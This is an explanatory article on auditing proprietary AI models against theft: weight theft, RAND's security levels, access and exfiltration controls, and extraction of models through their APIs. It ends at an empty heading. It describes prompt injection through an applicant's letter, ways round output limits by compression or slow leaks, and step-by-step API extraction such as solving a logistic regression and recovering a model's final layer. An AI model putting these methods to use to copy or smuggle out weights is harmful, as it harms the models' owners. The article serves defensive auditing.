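# Security audits of proprietary AI models against theft and extraction

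## What can be stolen from a model's owner, and what is a model security audit?

A security audit of a proprietary AI model examines how someone could steal the model and how hard the theft would be. A model is proprietary if its owner keeps its inner workings secret and sells or uses its output. Banks, insurers, software firms and the few leading AI laboratories own such models, and consultancies offer to test them. There are several ways to steal a model, and "audit" can mean several different jobs, so a buyer needs to know some terms to understand a proposal.

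### Why a finished model is worth stealing

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. The architecture is the fixed plan for how the weights combine with an input to produce an output. Anyone who has the file and knows the architecture can run the model. Customers usually get neither. They send queries through an API (application programming interface) to the owner's servers, which run the model and return only the answer.

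Training a model costs far more than running it. A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. A thief with the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, and RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, points out that the model is the whole product for many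 providers. A competitor could serve a stolen copy at negligible extra cost.

Most owners work on a smaller scale. For example, a lender might build a credit-scoring model that uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. Car dealers and comparison websites query it through an API. The computing for training cost very little, but the record of past loans was expensive because the lender lost money on every default in it. A rival that obtains the model benefits from that record without bearing the losses.

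### The routes of loss

Weight theft, the simplest case, means copying the model file. The lender's model sits in cloud storage, on the servers that score applicants, in backups and quite possibly on a data scientist's laptop. A contractor whose password still works after the contract ends could download an exact copy and run it on any machine, where the lender couldn't see it being used. RAND lists many ways to steal weights, from using stolen credentials to bribing staff, but it also says the size of leading models helps defenders, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. The lender doesn't have this protection, because a credit-scoring model may be small enough to email.

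It is hard to establish how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. These findings are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft, but a leak may matter just as much to the owner.

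A case from autumn 2026 is closer to what an ordinary company should worry about. Fireworks, a Californian firm that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on October 6. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that intruders came back on October 24 through a cloud provider that hosted the firm's development machines. In its first notice, Fireworks had reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. In November, according to 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, the company confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Incomplete weights are not a working model, and neither report mentions anyone running one. Still, the weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, and the intruders reached them through one of Fireworks'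 own suppliers.

In an extraction attack, the attacker reconstructs the model, or its behaviour, from its answers, without having to break in. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases: the attacker designs queries, records the answers and trains a copy on the resulting pairs. The attacker collects pairs (xᵢ, M(xᵢ)), where xᵢ is a query and M is the target model, within a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. The attacker then picks the copy M′ that minimises the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how far apart two answers are.

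A rival could copy the lender's model by opening an account as a comparison website, submitting fifty thousand invented applicants and training its own model on the scores. Customers are allowed to send every one of those queries. The rival's model is a different file, but it behaves much like the original. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the lender's model is unduly harsh on the self-employed, a high-fidelity copy will be too.

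Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is common and legitimate when the owner consents. An attacker can sometimes copy a simple model exactly. Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, which adds up twenty weighted inputs and a constant and converts the total into a probability. If the API returns that probability unrounded, each query gives the attacker one equation in twenty-one unknowns, so the attacker can solve for all of them by submitting twenty-one suitably varied applicants. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for large language models with billions of parameters, although an attacker may recover some components. Stealing such a model through its API therefore mostly means training an imitator, as in the distillation campaigns that AI developers reported in 2026.

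An owner can also lose the know-how behind a model, such as the training code, the recipe for cleaning the data, and the record of what failed. If an analyst at the lender moves to a rival and remembers that the timing of utility payments predicts default better than income does, the lender has lost know-how even though nobody has copied a file or queried the model. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many more people need to know it. Know-how can also be stolen as documents or code. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training advanced models. In September 2026, someone was offering code from Mistral for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral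 denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code closely resembled a leak from May. An audit can check who has access to the code repository, but it can do very little about what a departing analyst remembers.

### Attacks that are not model theft

Several better-known attacks on AI systems turn up in the same sales brochures, and they leave the owner in sole possession of the model.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will read, so that it does something its owner did not intend. If the lender uses a language model to summarise application letters, an applicant might write into the letter an order to recommend approval. The lender may make a bad loan, but the applicant has not obtained a copy of anything. (If the language model can also open the lender's files, an injected instruction could become one step in a theft, which is a reason to test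 for it.)

Training data extraction is an attempt to recover records that a model has memorised. Zhao and colleagues report that unusual or distinctively formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is the most exposed. If the lender trained a chatbot on old correspondence, someone might get it to reveal a borrower's phone number, a privacy breach that would harm the borrower.

A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation with a language model. Someone who extracts it learns how the operator configured the product, which can be worth money, but does not obtain the model itself.

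The confusion comes partly from how researchers use the terms. Zhao and colleagues use "model extraction" to cover copying a model's function, recovering its training data and stealing its prompts, but not prompt injection. "Extraction testing" in a proposal could therefore mean testing for any of the three, and testers' failure to obtain the system prompt is no evidence of how much it would cost to copy the model. The buyer should ask which of the three the price includes. From here on, "extraction" means only reconstructing the model.

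### Audit, penetration test, red team, certificate

In the strict sense, an audit compares something with requirements written beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, makes that order part of the definition. Suppose the lender's policy allows four named people to download the scoring model, and the auditor finds eleven in the access records. The mismatch is an audit finding. Without the policy, the auditor could offer only an opinion about whether eleven is too many.

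A penetration test is an attempt to break in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions of *penetration testing*. In the main one, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", typically under specific constraints. At the lender, the constraints might be two weeks, no contact with staff and no touching real applicants' data. The test produces a list of weaknesses the testers managed to exploit, which may include some that no policy mentions.

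A red-team exercise starts from an attacker's goal. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The lender might set the goal as "obtain a working copy of the scoring model" and let the team choose whether to deceive an employee, break into the cloud account or query the API. According to NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced on myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* page, these exercises extend the aims of penetration testing to an organisation's ability to mount an effective defence. At the lender, that would include whether anyone noticed the attack and how they responded.

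In AI, "red teaming" has taken on another meaning. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that AI red teaming often looks at harmful outputs, misuse and ways around a model's rules, whereas penetration testing looks at what an attacker could exploit under a defined threat model. The paper reasonably argues for combining the two. Until that happens, a company can pay for an "AI red team" that only tries to make a chatbot say offensive things and never checks whether anyone could copy the model.

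Certification is a written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements, as ISO's *conformity assessment* page explains. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. ISO/IEC's vocabulary classifies assessments by who controls them. If the lender hires a consultant to run an internal audit on its behalf and under its control, that is a first-party assessment, just as if the lender had checked itself. If a bank that plans to rely on the lender's scores sends its own auditor, the assessment is second-party. A third-party assessor must be independent of the lender and have no stake as a user. Even a third party's certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself.

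Sellers do not keep to these definitions, so the list of tests in the contract is a better guide than the service's name to whether it covers model theft. The security firm IOActive, for example, advertises model extraction testing alongside prompt injection under "AI application and device penetration testing".

### Who needs one, and what it examines

What a client can lose depends on how it got its model. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models or substantially extends them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the best. Such a developer is exposed to every route of loss, and its possible attackers include foreign intelligence services.

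The lender belongs to a larger and less studied group of enterprises that trained their own model or adapted someone else's with their own data. They have weights that could be stolen and often an API that outsiders can query, but only a fraction of a frontier developer's security staff. Many leave the hosting to a supplier, as Fireworks' customers did.

An enterprise that only rents a model has no weights to protect, so a model theft audit of its own systems is probably the wrong thing to buy. It can still lose its prompts, data and access keys, and the keys alone are worth stealing. 林 cites research by Google's security teams on criminals who resell access to language models at the victim's expense, with bills of up to $100,000 in a single day. The security of the model itself depends on the provider, and Gekker and colleagues conclude that companies that rent models cannot reliably assess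 it. Brundage and colleagues leave such companies out of their proposal, adding that an audit of one would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited.

An owner's audit has three parts. The first checks access controls, which determine who and what can reach the weights and training code. The second estimates extraction resistance, which is how much an attacker would have to spend to get a copy of a given quality through the API. The third tests query-pattern monitoring, which looks for signs of extraction in the content, volume, timing and origin of queries. Auditors can do some of this through black-box testing, with only a customer's access, but checking the access controls properly requires white-box testing, with access to internal systems, code and weights.

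Some parts of a model security audit are more mature than others. Auditors have checked passwords, permissions and storage for decades, and much of that practice also applies to a file of weights. Gekker and colleagues find that distillation does not fit existing audit procedures and that reliable tools for testing many AI-specific attacks do not yet exist. The paper discloses that Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories and would profit from more demand for them. However, a company that sells assessments has little to gain from admitting that some of the tools are missing.

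## How does an auditor check who can reach the weights?

An auditor lists every copy of the weights and every person or system that can read each copy, then tries to reach the copies without having been granted access. Most of this is ordinary security work. The right standard for the audit depends on which attackers the owner wants to keep out, because controls that would stop a hobbyist would barely slow down a foreign intelligence service.

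### Five kinds of thief

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is the most detailed yardstick for weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system altogether, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted employees). Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors, though not necessarily against an AI company. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent passwords won't protect a lender's model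 if an old backup sits in a public folder.

RAND also defines five classes of attacker by staff, time and budget, and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting know-how, reuses the five classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Main controls it adds |
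|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access only for relevant staff, an access log, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, tracking of copies, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme |
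| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outbound data, encryption in use, trial attempts to smuggle weights out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation or purpose-built hardware that cannot output weights, supervised access for everyone |

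The evidence behind the table is weaker than the table makes it look. RAND says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what higher levels could achieve. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. There is also a commercial interest, because the chief executive of the security firm Irregular co-wrote the framework, according to the firm's *Securing AI Model Weights* page. An auditor can establish whether a given control exists and works, but "This company is at SL3" is a judgement about how an attack would go, so the audit report should say who made it and on what grounds.

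SL2 is a sensible target for the lender, but it has a large gap because RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The contractor whose password still works is one of these risks, so the lender should adopt some insider controls from SL3 even if it never needs the rest.

### Finding every copy

An auditor first inventories the copies of the weights, because a control on one copy does not protect the others. RAND counts less secure extra copies as a separate attack vector. It looks for weights in five environments: training, research, the company's internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own machines.

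Training alone leaves many copies behind. Engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals, so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. Other copies include backups, the weights on the inference servers that answer queries, smaller versions made to cut running costs, and any held by the cloud host and business partners. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, said in the talk *Security* that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own machines.

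At the lender, the auditor would ask the data science team for its list of copies and then look for any the team forgot. Deployment scripts show where the servers fetch the model from, and the cloud bill may show storage that nobody can explain. The auditor can also search for files of the right size and type, or compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but converting or compressing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can find copies this way but can't prove that there are no others.

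At SL2, RAND expects the owner either to block stray copies with technical controls or to search for them regularly. At SL3, weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy. The auditor can easily match the copies against the approvals and report any unapproved copy.

### Who and what can read them

Staff are easier to track down than service accounts, the identities that programs use to log in to other programs. A company may have more service accounts than employees, and an account can stay active after its program falls out of use. Indirect access also matters. If the lender's nightly backup job can read the scoring model, anyone who can edit the backup job can read the model too. RAND therefore considers changes to any code that can reach the weights as sensitive as access to the weights.

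An auditor's list of who can reach the weights should include suppliers. In a case from April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, since the day the company announced its limited release. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment. This was unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights, but a list limited to Anthropic's employees would not have included the account.

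At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code against the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. It would bar third-party services from accessing the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access falls to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. At the lender, twenty people might be the whole department, so the limit of four in the lender's own policy is a better standard.

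### Testing the permissions

An account's actual access often differs from its listed permissions, because cloud systems combine individual rights with those of groups, inherited roles and old exceptions. The auditor therefore works out what each account can do and then tries it. For example, the auditor checks whether a marketing account can open the model file, whether last year's contractor can still log in, and whether a junior engineer's account can grant itself a more powerful role. The auditor's own access is also a risk, so the tests use a dummy file in the same folder as the weights instead of the weights themselves.

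Two-person approval needs particular attention because, RAND warns, people can bypass it by using a built-in override or by editing a file directly instead of using the approval tool. The auditor should try to make a change alone by each route. At SL3 and above, RAND wants the outside testers to have the system's design and code, along with an employee's credentials, so that they can simulate attacks by insiders as well as outsiders.

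Restricting access to the weight file is not enough if another tool can return its contents in pieces. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which a short program can call repeatedly until it has them all. Letting engineers run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors) is also dangerous, because they can work out the weights from the scores. Much of the popular software for debugging models or studying their internals gives full access and would fail at SL3.

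RAND suggests three replacements. Staff could use a few narrow functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code they like on a machine with a strict limit on output, or work freely in a room with no outside connections where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. The auditor goes through the tools that access the weights and checks which of these arrangements, if any, each one fits.

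### Logs, and other people's software

After the auditor has made a few deliberate attempts to read the weights, the logs should correctly show which account tried to read which copy, and when. The auditor then asks an administrator to try to delete those entries. At SL2, RAND calls for logs that accept new entries but no edits, and at SL4 it calls for hardware to enforce this, for instance a one-way connection to a separate network. The auditor can also time the response. If the auditor reads a dummy file at three in the morning from an unfamiliar device and nobody asks about it until the following Thursday, the owner can record a theft but is responding too slowly to stop it. An owner who reports "no sign of access" should also be able to show that the system was recording access at the time.

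A honeypot is a trap for intruders, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server that no employee has reason to open. Any access sets off an alarm. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they are ineffective, so an auditor shouldn't give much credit for having one.

Any program that loads the weights can also copy them, and most of those programs are written outside the company. RAND's examples of attacks through outside software include the December 2022 compromise of a component that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, depended on. They also include the breach at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

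The auditor compares the owner's software inventory with what the inference servers run, and checks whether the servers install new versions automatically before anyone has reviewed them. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the owner. At SL4, RAND adds SLSA Level 3, a specification for showing how software was built, but warns that it does not cover the other software a program depends on or rule out malicious code from the supplier itself. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much other code.

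### How fast could the file leave?

If a thief gets past all of this, the time needed to copy the weights is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. A one-terabyte file holds 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and most security teams won't have read the first alert by then. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, which doesn't prevent the theft but gives someone more time to notice it.

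To test a limit on outbound data, the auditor sends dummy data out of the weights server by every available route, including the backup system and the administrators' connections, and adds up how much gets through. The test covers every route because a cap on the main connection does little to prevent theft if the backup line runs at full speed.

RAND's suggested limits are far tighter than 10 megabits per second. In one SL3 arrangement, researchers run their own code against the weights, but total output stays below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. A server releasing 400 kilobytes an hour, in RAND's example, would need about 285 years to release a terabyte. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers a monthly quota of one gigabyte each, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas on a one-terabyte model, they could release 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of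 the weights, far above the 1 percent limit. An auditor who checks each quota separately would miss this.

At SL4, hardware limits everything that leaves the protected system to something like 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or less than 13 kilobits per second. If the system serves a chatbot, all its customers together would get roughly 350 tokens of text a second, which a popular service would immediately exceed. RAND reports a heated debate among experts about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation helps explain both positions, because the disruption depends almost entirely on how large the model is and how much output it must produce.

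There are several ways round a limit:

- **Compression.** Models often work decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16, the terabyte shrinks to 250 gigabytes and leaves in 2.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Part of a model may be worth having too, so RAND advises owners to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. That brings the nine days down to 22 hours.
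- **Slow leaks.** At 1 megabit per second, the full terabyte takes about three months. An alarm that looks for sudden bursts may never go off, so the owner also needs to track totals over weeks and across accounts.
- **Physical removal.** A drive in a coat pocket doesn't use the network. At SL4, RAND bans digital devices near the weights and has the owner remove or block USB ports.

None of this protects the lender much. A thief could copy out a 50-megabyte scoring model in 40 seconds at 10 megabits per second, and in just over five days even at 400 kilobytes an hour. The lender should spend its money on permissions and logs instead.

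### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. While the model runs, the weights are readable in memory, and whoever controls the machine can in principle copy them. That may include an administrator at the cloud host.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Typically, the owner uploads encrypted weights. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the code in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The owner's key service releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the code the owner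 approved. The code then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and returns the answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, and RAND attached conditions to it. The protected area must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. It must also withstand physical attack. In 2024, the versions for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, did not meet that last condition, and RAND did not consider the technology ready for production.

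A good test is to change a single line of the approved code and confirm that the key service refuses to release the key. The auditor can also check the attestation's signature against the manufacturer's records, rebuild the approved code from source to see whether the hash matches, confirm that debugging modes are off, and read the code for any way the weights could leak. The auditor can't inspect the chip, so the assurance depends on the manufacturer having designed it properly and kept its signing keys safe. The report should state that assumption. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it, and a thief could instead steal an unencrypted copy of the weights from a backup.

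### The engineer who took the plans

The case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding is a useful test for all these controls, because he got past those of a company with far more security staff than most. The US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, summarises the evidence at his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In about June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was founding his own company in China and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

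The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card, but included no weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. After an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The maximum sentences are 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

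An outbound limit designed for weights would not have stopped Ding's uploads. Two thousand pages of plain text come to a few megabytes, and he spread them over about a year, at fewer than 200 pages a month. A review of his last few weeks at the company would probably also have missed the theft, because the uploads had stopped eight months before he left and the December download went from his own account to his own computer.

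Other checks had a better chance. Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the company, might have caught the uploads if it could tell an employee's personal cloud account from the company's. An auditor can test this by uploading a harmless marked document from a staff laptop to a personal account with the employer's own cloud provider. Many companies allow traffic to their provider by default, and Google was its own provider. The auditor could also ask whether one engineer needed access to all that material, and whether anyone checks staff declarations about outside jobs. Colleagues may be better at detecting theft than any of these checks. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases that led to a conviction for taking an employer's data. An auditor can at least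 check whether employees know whom to tell about such behaviour.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

Ding's case falls within the scope of a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on know-how, which they call "algorithmic insights". They keep RAND's nine categories of attack and identify 44 vectors. Six are new, including shoulder surfing, former employees, and drawing secrets out of people in conversation.

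About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

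Know-how is scattered as well as small enough to remember. The same training recipe may exist as code, as a design document and in its developers' heads, and each version can leak in a different way. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design modern language models are built on, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Chat systems are another weak point. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took information about its technology.

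Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete set. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the security levels for weights. ISL1 adds little beyond ordinary security. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and the company follows a set procedure when someone leaves. ISL3 adds formal compartments, data loss prevention and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically and restricts travel and remote work. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and the controls include living quarters on site.

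These levels are supported by less evidence than the ones for weights. Twenty experts, ten of them participating asynchronously, gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. The experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about whether the upper ones would be worth the disruption. Few researchers would probably be willing to move into the living quarters. The lender needs roughly ISL2, and an auditor can check most of that, for instance by finding out who received the document on utility payments and whether anyone closed a departing analyst's accounts.

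### How far the leading developers have got

Public evidence about the leading developers' actual security is scarce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and finds that model weight security is a common element, but these policies only describe what the companies intend to do.

Thiergart gave the most direct estimate in May 2025, when she said that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She added that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some still seemed much lower. This was her own assessment, and she noted that nobody had stated it publicly. Her task force works with the industry, so she was well placed to know, but it also promotes stronger security, which gives it some reason to stress the shortfall. The estimate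 is a year and a half old, and the laboratories may well have improved since. If she was right, most of them could not yet count on stopping a determined insider or a well-funded criminal group, let alone a state. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an independent analysis, considered SL3 appropriate for the models of its time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

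Outside verification would settle the matter better than estimates. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sets out four options for AI. The strictest would combine legal requirements with government inspections and penetration tests. The loosest would let developers regulate themselves with some government help, and the researchers expect it to produce uneven security across the industry.

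## How does an auditor test what a model's answers give away?

A lender can secure every copy of its model's weights and still lose the model through its answers, which paying customers have to receive. To test how much the answers give away, an auditor acts as a rival would, querying the model as a customer, training a copy on the answers, and measuring how good the copy is and what it cost to make. A rival can work out some models from three queries with school algebra, but can at best imitate others.

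### Solving a small model exactly

The lender's twenty-input model would take twenty-one queries to solve. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve any logistic regression with d features if its API returns exact probabilities.

Suppose the lender's model used only two features, debt (x₁) and income (x₂), both in units of $10,000. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker wants to know w₁, w₂ and b. The second step is reversible, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each probability reveals one value of z. Three invented applicants are enough:

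| Debt | Income | Probability returned | z | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| $10,000 | $0 | 0.5000 | 0 | w₁ = 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $0 | $10,000 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can score anyone without paying for another query. The applicants have to differ in ways that reveal every weight. If the third one had $20,000 of debt and no income, the answer would only confirm what the second had shown, and the attacker still wouldn't know the weight on income.

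The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on ten million loans is no better protected than one trained on a thousand. Across their test data, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. On one of these, BigML, they made an exact copy of a decision tree (a model that sorts applicants through a series of questions) built from German credit records, with 1,150 queries in less than eleven minutes.

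The services have changed since 2016, but the algebra still works on any API that returns exact probabilities, and an auditor could try it on the lender's model in an afternoon. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to guess the unknowns and keep adjusting them to fit the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

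### Why a large model has to be imitated

Nobody can solve a whole large language model this way, partly because it is so large. Its API also usually returns only text. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to see how the output changes, as one can with an income figure, and the internal calculations are far more complex than those of the small networks that researchers have solved. However, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

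At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The final layer computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights. The length of that list is the model's hidden width. In a tiny model with two internal numbers and five scores, every set of scores is a mixture of the same two patterns, so once an attacker has seen two different sets, each new one is a combination of those two. To find the width of a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until every new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets that were not such combinations is the width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this count was 2,048, which matches its known width.

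The APIs of the time returned only the few highest scores, but they also let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. The researchers could read all the scores by combining these two features. With OpenAI's permission, they found the width of its model ada (1,024) for about $1 and the weights of its final layer for about $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after allowing for a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the answers alone. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. They didn't extract the final layer of either version, which they estimated would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

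OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the paper discussed was to forbid customers from using both features in one query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing score adjustment altogether would be safer, but honest customers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format.

The attack recovered only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. But each API feature it used looked harmless alone, so an auditor should list every optional setting and output the API offers and try them in combination.

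### How good are the imitations?

In distillation, researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a student on 10,000 answers from a teacher twice its size. On 500 competition maths problems, the teacher scored 78.4 percent and the student 67.8 percent. On coding problems, the teacher scored 98.8 percent and the student 91.5 percent. But the student was already capable before this training, so its scores don't show how much it learned from the teacher.

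Other student models have done better. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting models from distillation, cites students that matched or sometimes beat their teachers at a fraction of the cost. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites one that outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI model, after training on only tens of thousands of examples. Both papers may stress the threat because they propose defences against it. A student that beats its teacher on a maths test may also still be much worse at other tasks.

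The examples in that last case were reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. A student model can learn the method from a trace, but would have to guess it from the answer alone. The leading providers therefore hide the full trace and show customers a summary, but Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a project that recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. According to Xint, which disclosed it, the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models and could have made it cheaper to distil a rival. An auditor should therefore check that any reasoning data the API returns, encrypted or not, is useless outside the conversation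 it came from.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes attackers who ask a model to grade other work and explain its grading in detail, because the explanations reveal how it reasons. A test that collects only questions and answers would miss these explanations, which are also useful training material.

### Setting up the test

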